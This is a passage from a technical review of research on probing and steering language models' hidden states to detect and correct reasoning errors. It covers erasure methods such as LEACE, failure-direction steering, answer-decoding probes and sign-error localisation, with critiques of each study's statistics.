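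The damage from the shared axis is harder to explain. A typical contrast vector has a specificity ratio of 0.119, so its cosine with that axis is √(1 − 0.119) = 0.94, and a push of 1.5 along the vector is also a push of about 1.4 along the axis. Yet pushing along the shared axis reduced the score by 12.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the contrast vectors. The small difference in direction is unlikely to explain that gap, so the way Liu applied the vectors may matter more. In the targeted condition, the code first predicted the failure type from the hidden state and then selected a vector.

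Steering also lowered accuracy in smaller experiments. On 300 questions, a constant push along a contrast vector lowered accuracy by 8.0 points (39 answers repaired, 63 broken). In another 300-question experiment, at the temperature Liu had used to collect the training runs, targeted steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. When Liu steered only the first half of each answer, accuracy fell by 11.0 points. So the main experiment's finding that targeted vectors had no effect may not hold for the method in general.

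Liu reports a random-direction control for erasure but not for steering, so we can't tell how much of the 12.1-point loss would also have occurred with steering of the same size in a random direction. A rerun of three conditions suggests that steering disturbed the model more generally. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and the steered model gave the same letter 33% to 52% of the time. A bias towards one letter lowers accuracy on a multiple-choice exam even if the medical reasoning is unharmed.

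### Other models and tasks

Llama's results on 300 science and engineering questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, were much like its results on the medical questions. The failure-type vectors changed accuracy by 0.0 points, and the shared axis lowered it by 7.0 points (p = 0.017). Steering at several layers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, although it had made no significant difference on MedQA.

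Qwen2.5-7B is evidence against the claim that overlap causes the damage. Its overthinking vector overlaps with the shared axis about as much as Llama's does (specificity ratios of 0.152 and 0.119), but none of nine configurations changed its accuracy significantly. The changes ranged from −0.9 to +0.8 points, and steering along the shared axis itself changed accuracy by +0.5 points at α = 1.5 and +0.8 at α = 3. If overlap made steering harmful, we would expect some harm in Qwen too, unless a steering vector of the same length is much smaller relative to Qwen's hidden states.

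As a positive control, Liu steered Llama towards and away from refusal on 50 borderline prompts. The unsteered model refused four. It refused as many as nine when pushed towards refusal, and between three and five when pushed towards compliance. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the push towards refusal produced more refusals on seven prompts and fewer on none. If more and fewer refusals were equally likely, the probability of all seven prompts showing more would be (1/2)⁷ = 0.008, which is Liu's one-sided p-value.

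The refusal result shows that the code can change the model's behaviour, but not that the method could have corrected a wrong answer. The settings also differed from those in the medical experiments. The refusal vectors acted at layers 26 to 28 with strengths of 2 to 6, and had their largest effect at 6, four times the strength usually used there. A truthfulness vector that Liu tried on TruthfulQA brought gains of 0.3 to 3.1 points, none significant, whereas Li and colleagues had raised another model's score by more than 30 points with a different method. Liu acknowledges that nobody has yet established a multi-step reasoning task on which this kind of steering works, so a better positive control wasn't available.

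### Erasing the overthinking direction

Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered Llama's accuracy on the 1,273 questions by 3.6 percentage points. It made 177 correct answers wrong and 131 wrong answers right. McNemar's z is 46/√308 = 2.6, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.01.

The comparison run happened to score near the top of the unsteered model's range. Accuracy after erasure was 63.5%, which implies a baseline of 67.1%. Against the 65.1% baseline from the experiments with contrast vectors, the loss would have been 1.6 points instead of 3.6. McNemar's test allows for random variation between two runs, so the high baseline is no reason to dismiss the result, but it does suggest that repeated runs might give a smaller estimate of the loss.

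On a subset of 300 of the 1,273 questions, erasing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 and a range from −2.0 to +3.3. Liu reports that erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on the same subset, a larger loss than any random direction caused. But a net loss of 11 answers out of 300 would be 3.7 points and a net loss of 12 would be 4.0, so the 3.9 figure must come from a different number of questions or from an error.

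Liu reports p < 0.02 for the comparison with random directions. Ranking the overthinking direction among ten random ones can't give a p-value below 1/11, so the calculation must assume a distribution. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of exactly 1.8 gives about 0.015 for the reported difference of 3.9 points. But Liu estimated the mean and standard deviation from only ten directions, and accounting for that raises the one-sided p-value to about 0.03. This is moderate evidence that the overthinking direction does more harm than a random one.

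The random erasures were also much gentler. If a push of 1.5 is 17% of a state's length, the state is about 9 units long, and a random direction typically holds about 9/64 = 0.14 of it. The overthinking direction could hold many times more, especially as Liu's projection removes the whole coordinate, including the part that all runs have in common. *Steering the Language Axis* avoids this by keeping the average state μ:

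h′ = h − (v·(h − μ))v

Erasing a failure direction can ruin correct answers if it also changes the average value along that direction. In the earlier toy model, whose error flag points partly along the task coordinate, plain erasure of the contrast vector (0.6, −0.8) moved every state to (1.28, 0.96). This put the task coordinate below the threshold of 1.5 and made all 80 correct answers wrong. The average value along that vector, across the 80 correct and 20 failed runs, is 1. Erasure that keeps this average moves every state to (1.88, 0.16) instead, and all 80 answers stay correct. Both versions remove the difference between correct and failed runs equally well, so the damage from plain erasure comes entirely from moving the average.

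### LEACE and whitening

The abstract calls the intervention LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), but Liu did not test the full method, as a footnote explains. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) start from the theorem that linear classifiers can predict a label no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. Many projections make these averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the states least.

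It works in three steps. First, subtract the average state and whiten the result. Then find the part of each state that lies along the difference between the classes. Finally, undo the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original state. In symbols,

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the whitened difference between the classes.

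To see why whitening matters, suppose that, measured from their average, states have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. Let the class averages differ by (1, 1). Plain erasure and LEACE both subtract some multiple of (1, 1) from a state (x, y):

- Plain erasure subtracts 0.5x + 0.5y times (1, 1).
- LEACE subtracts 0.1x + 0.9y times (1, 1).

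Plain erasure and LEACE both remove the gap between the class averages, but the average squared change to a state is 5.0 for plain erasure and 1.8 for LEACE. For example, plain erasure moves the state (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5), while LEACE moves it to (2.7, −0.3). If later layers rely on the first coordinate, they lose half of its value under plain erasure and a tenth under LEACE.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain erasure is the smallest possible change when the states have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. Liu's states are far from meeting these conditions because they vary mostly along a few dozen axes.

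A cruder erasure method can make a model seem to depend on a concept much more than it does. Belrose and colleagues removed all linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. When they used LEACE, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. It rose to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't preserve the average or account for correlations between features. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the older method alone would have overestimated the effect. Liu's projection lacks the same two adjustments, so the loss of 3.6 points may also be an overestimate.

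The choice of erasure method can change which layer shows the largest effect. In BERT, an earlier language model, a method that removed 360 dimensions had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, had its largest effect at layer 11.

Liu also tried removing a whitened direction, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points (p = 0.12), and suggests that whitening partly separates the overthinking signal from the task computation. A simpler possible explanation is that this version erased only about half as much of the gap between the class averages. Liu whitened the contrast vector but projected it out of unwhitened states. Its cosine with the original vector was 0.86, so √(1 − 0.86²) = 0.51 of the gap remained. The two accuracy losses also differ by only 1.5 points, barely more than the standard error of the 3.6-point loss from the original direction, which is about 1.4. The full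 LEACE projection would remove the whole gap, keep the average and change the states less.

It is also unclear whether the plain version, which lowered the model's accuracy, removed the failure signal on new questions. When Liu removed all three contrast vectors from the data used to compute them, the accuracy of classifying failure types fell from 51.4% to 25.8%. Classification accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when Liu computed the vectors on one half of the data and tested on the other. A small error in the estimated vectors leaves a small gap between the classes' average states, and a probe can still use that gap along axes where the states hardly vary.

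*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when a perfect linear erasure makes the class averages equal, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, and a linear score may still have an AUROC other than 0.5. Later layers can also write the signal back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* erased its direction at all 80 layers, whereas Liu erased at only one.

### What could explain the damage?

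Liu considers two explanations equally consistent with the results. The first is that the model's failure signal and its task computation share directions, so a vector that erases the signal also removes something the task needs. The second is that the direction is itself part of correct reasoning, as in world B, and there is no separate signal to remove.

The two explanations make different predictions about erasers that Liu did not try. If the signal merely overlaps with the task computation, some other direction might predict failure and be safe to erase, and a search like the one Wollschläger and colleagues ran for refusal could find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, an eraser that removes one label while preserving the covariance between the states and a second label. It could remove correctness while preserving the letter the model is about to choose. If the direction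 is part of correct reasoning, such methods should keep failing, although repeated failure would not prove this explanation.

A third possibility is that the erasure moved the states outside their usual range. Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces, and a large erasure may also give later layers inputs unlike any in training. Accuracy could then fall even if the direction had no role in answering medical questions. The random erasures don't rule this out, because they moved the states so little.

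Liu argues that the overthinking direction can't be merely correlated with failure, because erasing it damages correct answers. That would follow if the random erasures had changed the states as much as the overthinking erasure did. A fairer comparison would preserve the average state, match the size of the change and use at least 19 random directions. Another good test would be to swap the value on the overthinking direction between two correct runs, which would keep the value within its normal range. If the swap still damaged answers, the case that the model needs the direction would be much stronger.

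## Can a correctness signal be used to correct the answer?

Liu's targeted vectors corrected about as many medical answers as they made wrong. But a wrong answer on a medical exam can have many causes. Nwadike and colleagues reduced the uncertainty about the cause by training their own four-layer model, with 3 million parameters, on a puzzle in which a program can check every step.

### A search puzzle

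The puzzle, ChainSearch, is based on the numbers round of the game show Countdown. The player gets six numbers and has to add, subtract, multiply and divide some of them to reach a target. The model writes out its search, and writes BACK whenever it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier set of numbers. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might compute 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then find 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. After training, the model solved 71% of new puzzles.

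Nwadike and colleagues looked for directions that predict whether the final answer is right, and for directions that predict whether the target is still reachable without going back. The paper's example of an unreachable position is wrong. After 6 × 75 = 450, the player has 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, and can still reach 425 with 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10). This doesn't matter if only the example is wrong. If the program that labelled the positions made the same mistake, the results on reachability are unreliable, but the results on final answers are not affected.

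They tried three kinds of direction: probe weights, contrast vectors, and vectors trained by gradient descent to make a correct final answer more likely. In their main comparison, which steered the model's attention heads, no setting repaired more than 5 of 256 answers. Contrast vectors repaired 5 and broke 4, and trained vectors repaired 5 and broke 3. Probe weights applied to all 22 heads repaired 3 and broke 7. If the model fails 29% of puzzles, about 74 of the 256 answers were wrong before steering, so the best settings repaired about 7% of them.

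A net gain of 2 answers out of 256 is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to +3.0, so a single test of this size could miss a small improvement. But the researchers tested 236 settings and found no consistent gain. If the contrast vector moves runs towards success, reversing it should do harm, yet neither sign was consistently better. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. However, the researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 puzzles, about five of which would have been failures, so they could easily have missed a better strength.

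The failure of the trained vectors is the most surprising, because their training directly targeted the right answer. But training kept the model's written search fixed and rewarded only the final expression, whereas in the test the model wrote a new search. The same vector also had to work for puzzles with different solutions, so it couldn't supply the solution to any particular puzzle.

### A looped model

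*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar search in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. The steering directions were chosen in seven ways. Four were the probe's weights, a rescaled version of them, the contrast vector and the gradient of a probe's score. The other three came from small trained add-ons. Steering changed the text, and the effect grew with steering strength and lasted for about 32 tokens. But no method consistently changed the success rate on new questions. For one add-on, trained by reinforcement learning, reward rose during training, but it then did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

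These tests were small, and they used directions from older probes rather than from the probe that scored the correct answer higher in 74% of same-question pairs. They therefore provide little evidence about whether that probe's direction could fix wrong answers.

The study also tried to create the missing link by training a small set of extra weights to associate adding a fixed direction with correct answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by +0.8 points (interval −3.6 to +5.0). The extra weights themselves lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

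The probe was more useful for choosing between finished answers. On 32 questions for which the model had written four answers, some right and some wrong, a correctness probe picked a right one 27 times. Random choice would average 20.7. A selector that used only surface features, such as length, picked a right one 24 times, and the study had too few questions to tell whether the probe was better. Still, choosing only requires scoring answers that already exist, while steering has to make the model produce a right one.

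### Code from diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps, so it can have a signal about correctness while much of its answer can still change. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models that write code. Its contrast vectors reached within-problem AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. In one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the vector also detected small planted errors, such as `<=` in place of `<`, with an AUROC of 0.67. The researchers picked the best layer on the same data they used for scoring, so the figures for the six models may be slightly too high.

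They then steered DiffuCoder while it wrote:

| Push | Share of programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Ten random directions, on average | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Steering the model towards failing did much more damage than steering it in a random direction, so the direction affects the model's output. But steering towards passing didn't help. In a second experiment on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing, and 5 when steered towards failing. Steering towards failing also reduced the number of programs that compiled from 26 to 16, so broken syntax could account for all ten lost solutions. When the model was steered towards passing only at positions that were still blank, it solved 15 tasks, the same as without steering.

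Miglani and colleagues also trained a vector to make reference solutions more likely, using only eight of them. It lowered the number of solved tasks to 5.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an effect of +9.1 points for a learned correctness direction in Qwen2-7B and −0.8 for a random one. These figures compare the strongest push along the direction with the strongest push against it, so they don't show whether steering improved on no steering, as a repair must. DiffuCoder's direction has an effect of +9.0 points by the same measure (38.8 − 29.8), even though pushing towards passing made the model worse than leaving it alone.

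A correctness direction may also control something other than correctness. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) steered LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, along a correctness direction on 200 maths problems. This steering had a much larger effect than random directions on how strongly the model endorsed the answer it had already given. When the model generated its answers again with the same steering, its accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.33).

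Miglani and colleagues suggest that a signal that only marks a program as wrong has too little detail to repair it. One failing program needs a different loop condition and another needs a different algorithm, but a contrast vector averages over both. They also mention that later layers may compensate for steering with the vector.

### Clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a more practical kind of error. They gave two models 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which included a hazard that needed action. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45%). A probe on its hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, and the paper describes the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

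That gap comes from subtracting a hit rate of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, which are different kinds of score. Part of the probe's success may also come from how the dataset was built. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A detector that separated the cases only by these two sources would have an AUROC of about 83%.

The team tried several interventions. In Qwen, they adjusted learned features associated with hazards. They also added the difference between the average state on detected hazards and the average state on missed ones, once at layer 22 and once at layer 23. The other model, Steerling-8B, routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

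| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

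Most rows show no net repair, and some are hard to interpret. Turning hazard concepts off repaired more misses than turning them on, which makes little sense if the concepts mean what their names suggest. Adjusting learned features changed no verdicts, even with random features, so that intervention may have been too weak. At strength 1, a random direction repaired 7 misses, more than the real direction did. The original verdicts came from a run in which the model sampled its words, while the steered model always chose the most likely word, so this difference alone may have changed a few verdicts.

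The last row is different because steering repaired 19 cases and broke only 4, a clear net gain (McNemar's |z| is about 3) that would raise the hit rate from 45% to 56%. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that steering has fundamental limits. Before crediting the gain to the direction, one would want to compare it with random pushes of the same strength and count the harmless cases that the steered model now flags.

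False alarms matter here because every case in the table is a hazard, so the right answer is always "hazard". The difference between detected and missed hazards is therefore also a direction towards that answer. It could correct misses even if it contained no general signal of correctness, and it would push the model towards the wrong answer for a harmless patient.

### Reading the answer instead of the verdict

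*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports the clearest success. Its probe predicts an answer rather than whether the model's answer is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha also worked on the diffusion study.

Each prompt in this task lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word (such as "baker: paint"), then 64 random tokens, and then asks for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't recall them from training. The explanation that Cheang and colleagues gave for many factual-error probes therefore can't apply here.

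The researchers trained a linear probe on each of 16 models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, to pick the right action word from a pool of 25. They fitted the probe on one set of prompts, chose its layer on another and tested it on a third. They then looked only at prompts the model had answered wrongly, which excluded two models that made too few errors. On the other 14, the probe picked the right word 32% of the time on average. That is 19.6 points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed words at random. A *legible failure* is one in which the probe can recover the right answer although the model gives a wrong one.

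On average, the probe was wrong on about two thirds of the failures. The share it got right varied widely between models, from 65% for OPT-1.3B to 8% for Pythia-410M, and tended to be higher for models that were better at the task.

A probe could beat the 12.5% baseline without using the question, for example by favouring recently listed words. To test this, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of its nouns in turn. A probe whose output doesn't depend on the question would give the same word every time and be right once in eight. The probes averaged about 50%, so their output does depend on the question. However, this control seems to include questions that the models answer correctly. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 97.8% on it and was right on 97.9% of the original prompts. The control therefore shows what the probes read in general, and a version restricted to failures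 would be stronger evidence about what they read when the model fails.

### Disagreement as a warning

Because the probe names an answer, one can check whether the model's output agrees with it. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn this into a *signed disagreement score*:

score = the probe's confidence, if the probe and the model agree

score = −(the probe's confidence), if they disagree

Suppose the probe is 90% confident on two prompts, and the model agrees with it on the first but not the second. The signed scores are 0.9 and −0.9, which mark the second prompt as a likely failure. The score needs the sign because the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

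The researchers compared this score with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring words. Averaged over the 16 models, the signed score had an AUROC 0.079 higher (interval 0.036 to 0.126), while the probe's unsigned confidence was only 0.003 higher. The signed score's gain over the entropy of the model's output, the best simple measure of uncertainty that needs no probe, was 0.025, with an interval that includes zero.

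In six models, the researchers froze the probe and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of that text. The score still outperformed the model's confidence by an average of 0.100.

### Pushing towards the decoded answer

For the repair, they first computed the average state μ for each action word. If the model's output was the word e and the probe decoded the word c, they changed the state at the end of the question to

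h′ = h + α‖h‖ × (μ_c − μ_e)/‖μ_c − μ_e‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With α = 0.5, the push was half as long as the state itself, about three times the relative strength that Liu usually used. If the probe and the model agree, the two averages are the same and the researchers add nothing. The method never uses the true answer to the prompt it is repairing, though the probe and the averages come from labelled training data.

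They tested it on eight models, with 256 tokens of distracting text and six pairs per prompt, so chance accuracy was 16.7%. The last three columns give the share of wrong answers corrected by a push towards the probe's answer, by a push of the same length in a random direction, and by a push towards the true answer (the *gold target*).

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Probe's answer | Random | Gold target |
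|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 79% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 79% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
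| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0). The team repeated the experiment three times on four of the models, with new prompts each time, and accuracy rose in all 12 runs.

The repair also broke right answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally answered about 128 of 400 test prompts correctly. The repair broke about 46 of those answers and corrected about 84 wrong ones. Random pushes did comparable damage, preserving 71% to 96% of right answers depending on the model, so some of the losses may come from the size of the push. The gold target preserved every right answer, but only because the true answer and the output are already the same word when the model is right.

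Pushing towards the true answer instead of the probe's answer helps to show what limits the repair. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this repaired 94% of failures, compared with 31% for the probe's answer, so the probe was the main limit. In DeepSeek-Coder, pushing towards the true answer repaired only 18%. Even a perfect probe would hardly have helped there, because pushing at that layer gave little control over the output.

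The high gold-target figures also suggest that the push writes an answer into the state, whether or not the model had stored it. If the model always output the answer it was pushed toward, its accuracy would equal the probe's, so someone who only wanted the right word could print the probe's answer without steering. The experiment is more valuable as a causal test, which is how Ravulapalli and colleagues present it. In most of these models, the differences between the answers' average states control the output, while random directions of the same length do not.

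They also added a reminder to the prompt, just before the question, that stated the probe's answer. This raised the accuracy of six models by 20.5 points on average, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 28% to 69%. DeepSeek-Coder's gain is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which its probe was right on only 14% of failures. Even if the model had accepted every correct reminder and kept every right answer, such a probe would have raised its accuracy to only about 38%. The reminders used a probe on a different layer, which may have been more accurate. The researchers no longer have the records for individual prompts, so nobody can check whether it was.

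A separate implementation gave weaker results. It used four pairs, no distracting text, and a fixed layer instead of one chosen for each model. In all eight models tested, the probes identified the right word on 47% to 80% of failures, against a baseline of 25%. In four Pythia models, steering repaired 25% to 59% of failures, compared with 7% to 14% for random pushes. In four small models from other families, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, steering repaired at most 19%, and even steering toward the gold target repaired only 13% to 38%. Pushing at the fixed layer often failed to change the output in these models, although the probes could identify the right word there.

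### Why might answer content work better than a verdict?

One explanation is that different failures require different corrections. Suppose a model has one coordinate for each of three answers and gives the answer with the largest value. If it answers A when B is right, the correction is to add a vector such as (−1, 1, 0). If it answers B when A is right, the correction is (1, −1, 0). When every mistake is as common as its reverse, these corrections average to (0, 0, 0), and no single vector fixes all the failures. A fourth coordinate could still mark failures, like the flag in world A, but clearing it would not change the answer.

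The binding probe avoids this problem because it supplies a new target for each prompt. The explanation also fits the triage result, where a fixed vector did repair some misses. Every miss there needed the same change, from "no hazard" to "hazard", so the pushes would not cancel out.

No study has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of push on the same task. The binding study also differs from the failed attempts in other ways that could matter as much. It steered only when the probe and the model disagreed, chose the layer separately for each model, and needed to change just one word. Its pushes were also stronger than Liu's, but strength can't fully explain the difference in results, since Miglani and colleagues failed with pushes of 40% of the state's typical length.

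Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the binding experiment with a fixed contrast vector between right and wrong answers, using the same layer, strength and prompts. If this vector corrected few answers while pushing towards the decoded target corrected many, the difference would probably be due to what the two vectors represent. On Liu's medical questions, researchers could train a probe to identify the right option, push the model towards that option, and compare the results with those from a fixed correctness vector.

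Even if the explanation is right, it may not extend far beyond tasks like this one. The binding task is synthetic, its answers are single tokens, and the right answer is always in the prompt. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, Pythia-1.4B's probe did little better than the baseline on failures. In a task like ChainSearch, a failed search may never have found a solution, so the hidden state would contain no right answer for a probe to decode.

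## Do models register errors in a different place from where they make them?

In world A, the network sets its error flag in a different part of its state from the computation that goes wrong. To look for such a flag in a real model, researchers have to find both the part that produces a wrong answer and any part that responds to the error.

### One wrong sign

Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83. Its only error was writing a minus sign where it needed a plus. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied errors like this in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, using problems on determinants and integration by parts. They collected 1,528 solutions with a wrong sign and 1,725 correct ones, then replayed each solution through the model that wrote it, up to the sign in question.

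At that point they measured the *lead* of the written sign, which is the model's score for that sign minus its score for the other one. A lead of x makes the written sign eˣ times as probable as the other. They used the logit lens to follow the lead from layer to layer. In most errors it peaked in the last quarter of the network (72% to 97% of errors on determinants, depending on the model, and 70% to 100% on integration by parts). The lead peaked just as late for correct signs, except in Gemma-3-27B on determinants. The late peak doesn't prove that the error begins there, because the sign may depend on earlier processing that the logit lens can't detect, as in some of Nadaf's experiments.

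Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the lead is roughly a sum of one contribution per layer. In most of the models a few late layers contributed most of it, such as layers 77 and 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, and the same layers wrote right signs and wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues sort them by the sign they favour. A *stamp* always pushes towards minus, and an *amplifier* pushes towards whichever sign the model is writing. A layer that checked the work would push towards the right sign instead:

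| Sign written | Right sign | Stamp pushes | Amplifier pushes | Check pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | + |
| + | + | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | + | − |

On determinants, layer 75 in Qwen acted as a stamp rather than a check. It pushed towards minus by 0.72 on average when Qwen wrote a wrong plus, and by 1.02 when Qwen wrote a correct plus, which a check would not do. Layer 79 in Llama pushed towards plus in both cases, so it is an amplifier.

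The study's best candidate for a check is layer 77 in Qwen, which pushes hardest towards plus when the model writes plus. Agarwal and colleagues call it a *rescue layer* because it opposes the stamp, and they suggest that Qwen makes its errors when nothing opposes its tendency to write minus. However, a layer that only amplified an existing lean towards plus would also push towards plus on those runs, so this pattern alone doesn't show that Qwen checks its signs.

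### Removing the minus

If the late layers write the sign along one direction, subtracting that direction should change the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 of their cases to choose the layers, the direction and the thresholds for success, and recorded their predictions before scoring the other 2,253. Of the 29 predictions, 23 held. In Llama, subtracting the direction flipped the sign in 13 of 14 new cases where the model had wrongly written minus during integration by parts. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across the whole experiment.

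Correct answers changed too. These are the results for determinants at the strongest setting, from both sets of cases:

| Share of signs that flipped | Gemma | Mistral | Phi | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus | 39% | 34% | 3% | 35% | 28% |
| Correct minus | 59% | 63% | 1% | 95% | 42% |
| Wrong plus | 2% | 55% | 3% | 43% | 0% |
| Correct plus | 10% | 79% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama lost 131 of its 138 correct minus signs but none of its 72 correct plus signs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents minus, not error. In another experiment that fits this conclusion, they replaced a layer's state in a failed run with its average state in correct runs. This repaired almost nothing, because the two states were the same at the stamp layers.

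Subtracting the minus direction turned 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs into minus signs, although it should only push the model towards plus. In Mistral, it disrupted every group. In Qwen, on integration by parts, it flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs without breaking any correct ones. The direction may not need to encode correctness to do this, since wrong signs would be easier to flip if the model favoured them by a smaller margin. But selective repair was still possible there, so the conclusion doesn't hold equally well in every case.

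Phi-4 hardly responded, although its sign peaked late more consistently than in any other model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to large leads and to redundancy, with about 15 late layers writing the sign. The median lead on Phi's determinant errors was 17.8, which makes the wrong sign about 54 million times as probable as the right one. Redundancy is an incomplete explanation, because disabling the 15 layers that contributed most lowered the lead by only 1.34. If those layers were only duplicating one another's work, disabling all of them should have removed most of the lead, so something else must be sustaining it.

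The paper also proposes that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Its results suggest the opposite, because Llama, its purest amplifier, had the highest flip rate, and Qwen, its purest stamp, flipped much less often. These flips are all changes to a single token in a replayed solution. The researchers couldn't score complete new solutions at scale, because at high strengths the models often failed to reach a final answer.

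### A task variable with the wrong value

The sign direction could easily be mistaken for a failure direction. Suppose a dataset contains only places where the right sign is plus. Every failed run writes minus there and every successful run writes plus, so the contrast vector between failed and successful runs lies along the sign direction. A probe on it would detect every failure, and steering along it would seem to correct errors, as it did in 13 of Llama's 14 cases. At places where the right sign is minus, the same probe would mark every correct run as a failure and every failure as correct. Steering would introduce errors there, as it did in integration by parts, where it made all 24 of Llama's correct minus signs wrong. The hazard direction in the triage study could have the same weakness.

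A dataset with both kinds of place would expose the problem. Let s be the sign written and r the right sign, each 1 or −1. The run fails when s and r differ. A linear probe on these two values gives a score of as + br + c, where a, b and c are constants:

| | s | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | a + b + c |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c |
| Failed | 1 | −1 | a − b + c |
| Failed | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c |

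If the four cases are equally common, the average score is c for both correct and failed runs. Comparing each failure with each success gives differences of 2a, −2a, 2b and −2b, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the constants are. The state can therefore contain both the written sign and the right sign without having a linear direction for failure. To create such a direction, the network has to compare the two signs and store the result, for example as the product sr.

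Any failure probe can be tested on data where each answer appears as often among right runs as among wrong ones. The probe then can't succeed just by detecting which answer the model gave, though it could still be detecting difficulty or another signal that accompanies failure.

### A check that doesn't use the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this kind of comparison in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge whether solutions to short word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", were valid. To find the parts of the models responsible, they used an approximation of *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes.

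Attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which the paper calls *consistency heads*, did much of the error detection. These heads attend strongly from a digit of the final answer to the digit in the same position in the sum's result when the two digits are equal. With 16 and 13, the first digits match but the second digits don't, and the models could use that difference to reject the solution.

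The consistency heads compare one written number with another, not with the true sum, so they don't register the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", where both results are 16. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only about 12% of such cases right. When Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with outputs from a problem whose numbers disagreed, the model detected many more of these errors, which shows that the heads influence its judgment.

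All four models gave the right result every time they were asked for the sum, but a probe could recover that result only in the upper layers, after the consistency heads had finished. The researchers therefore took the state from layer 22 at the first digit of the result, where the model has just computed which digit should come next, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the consistent errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on errors it could already detect. A case counted as correct only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted a correct version, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" wouldn't explain the gain.

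These models check and calculate in different places, which makes the check worse because it can't use the result of the calculation. A signal from the consistency heads might be fairly safe to erase, but it would still miss every error that the solution repeats consistently.

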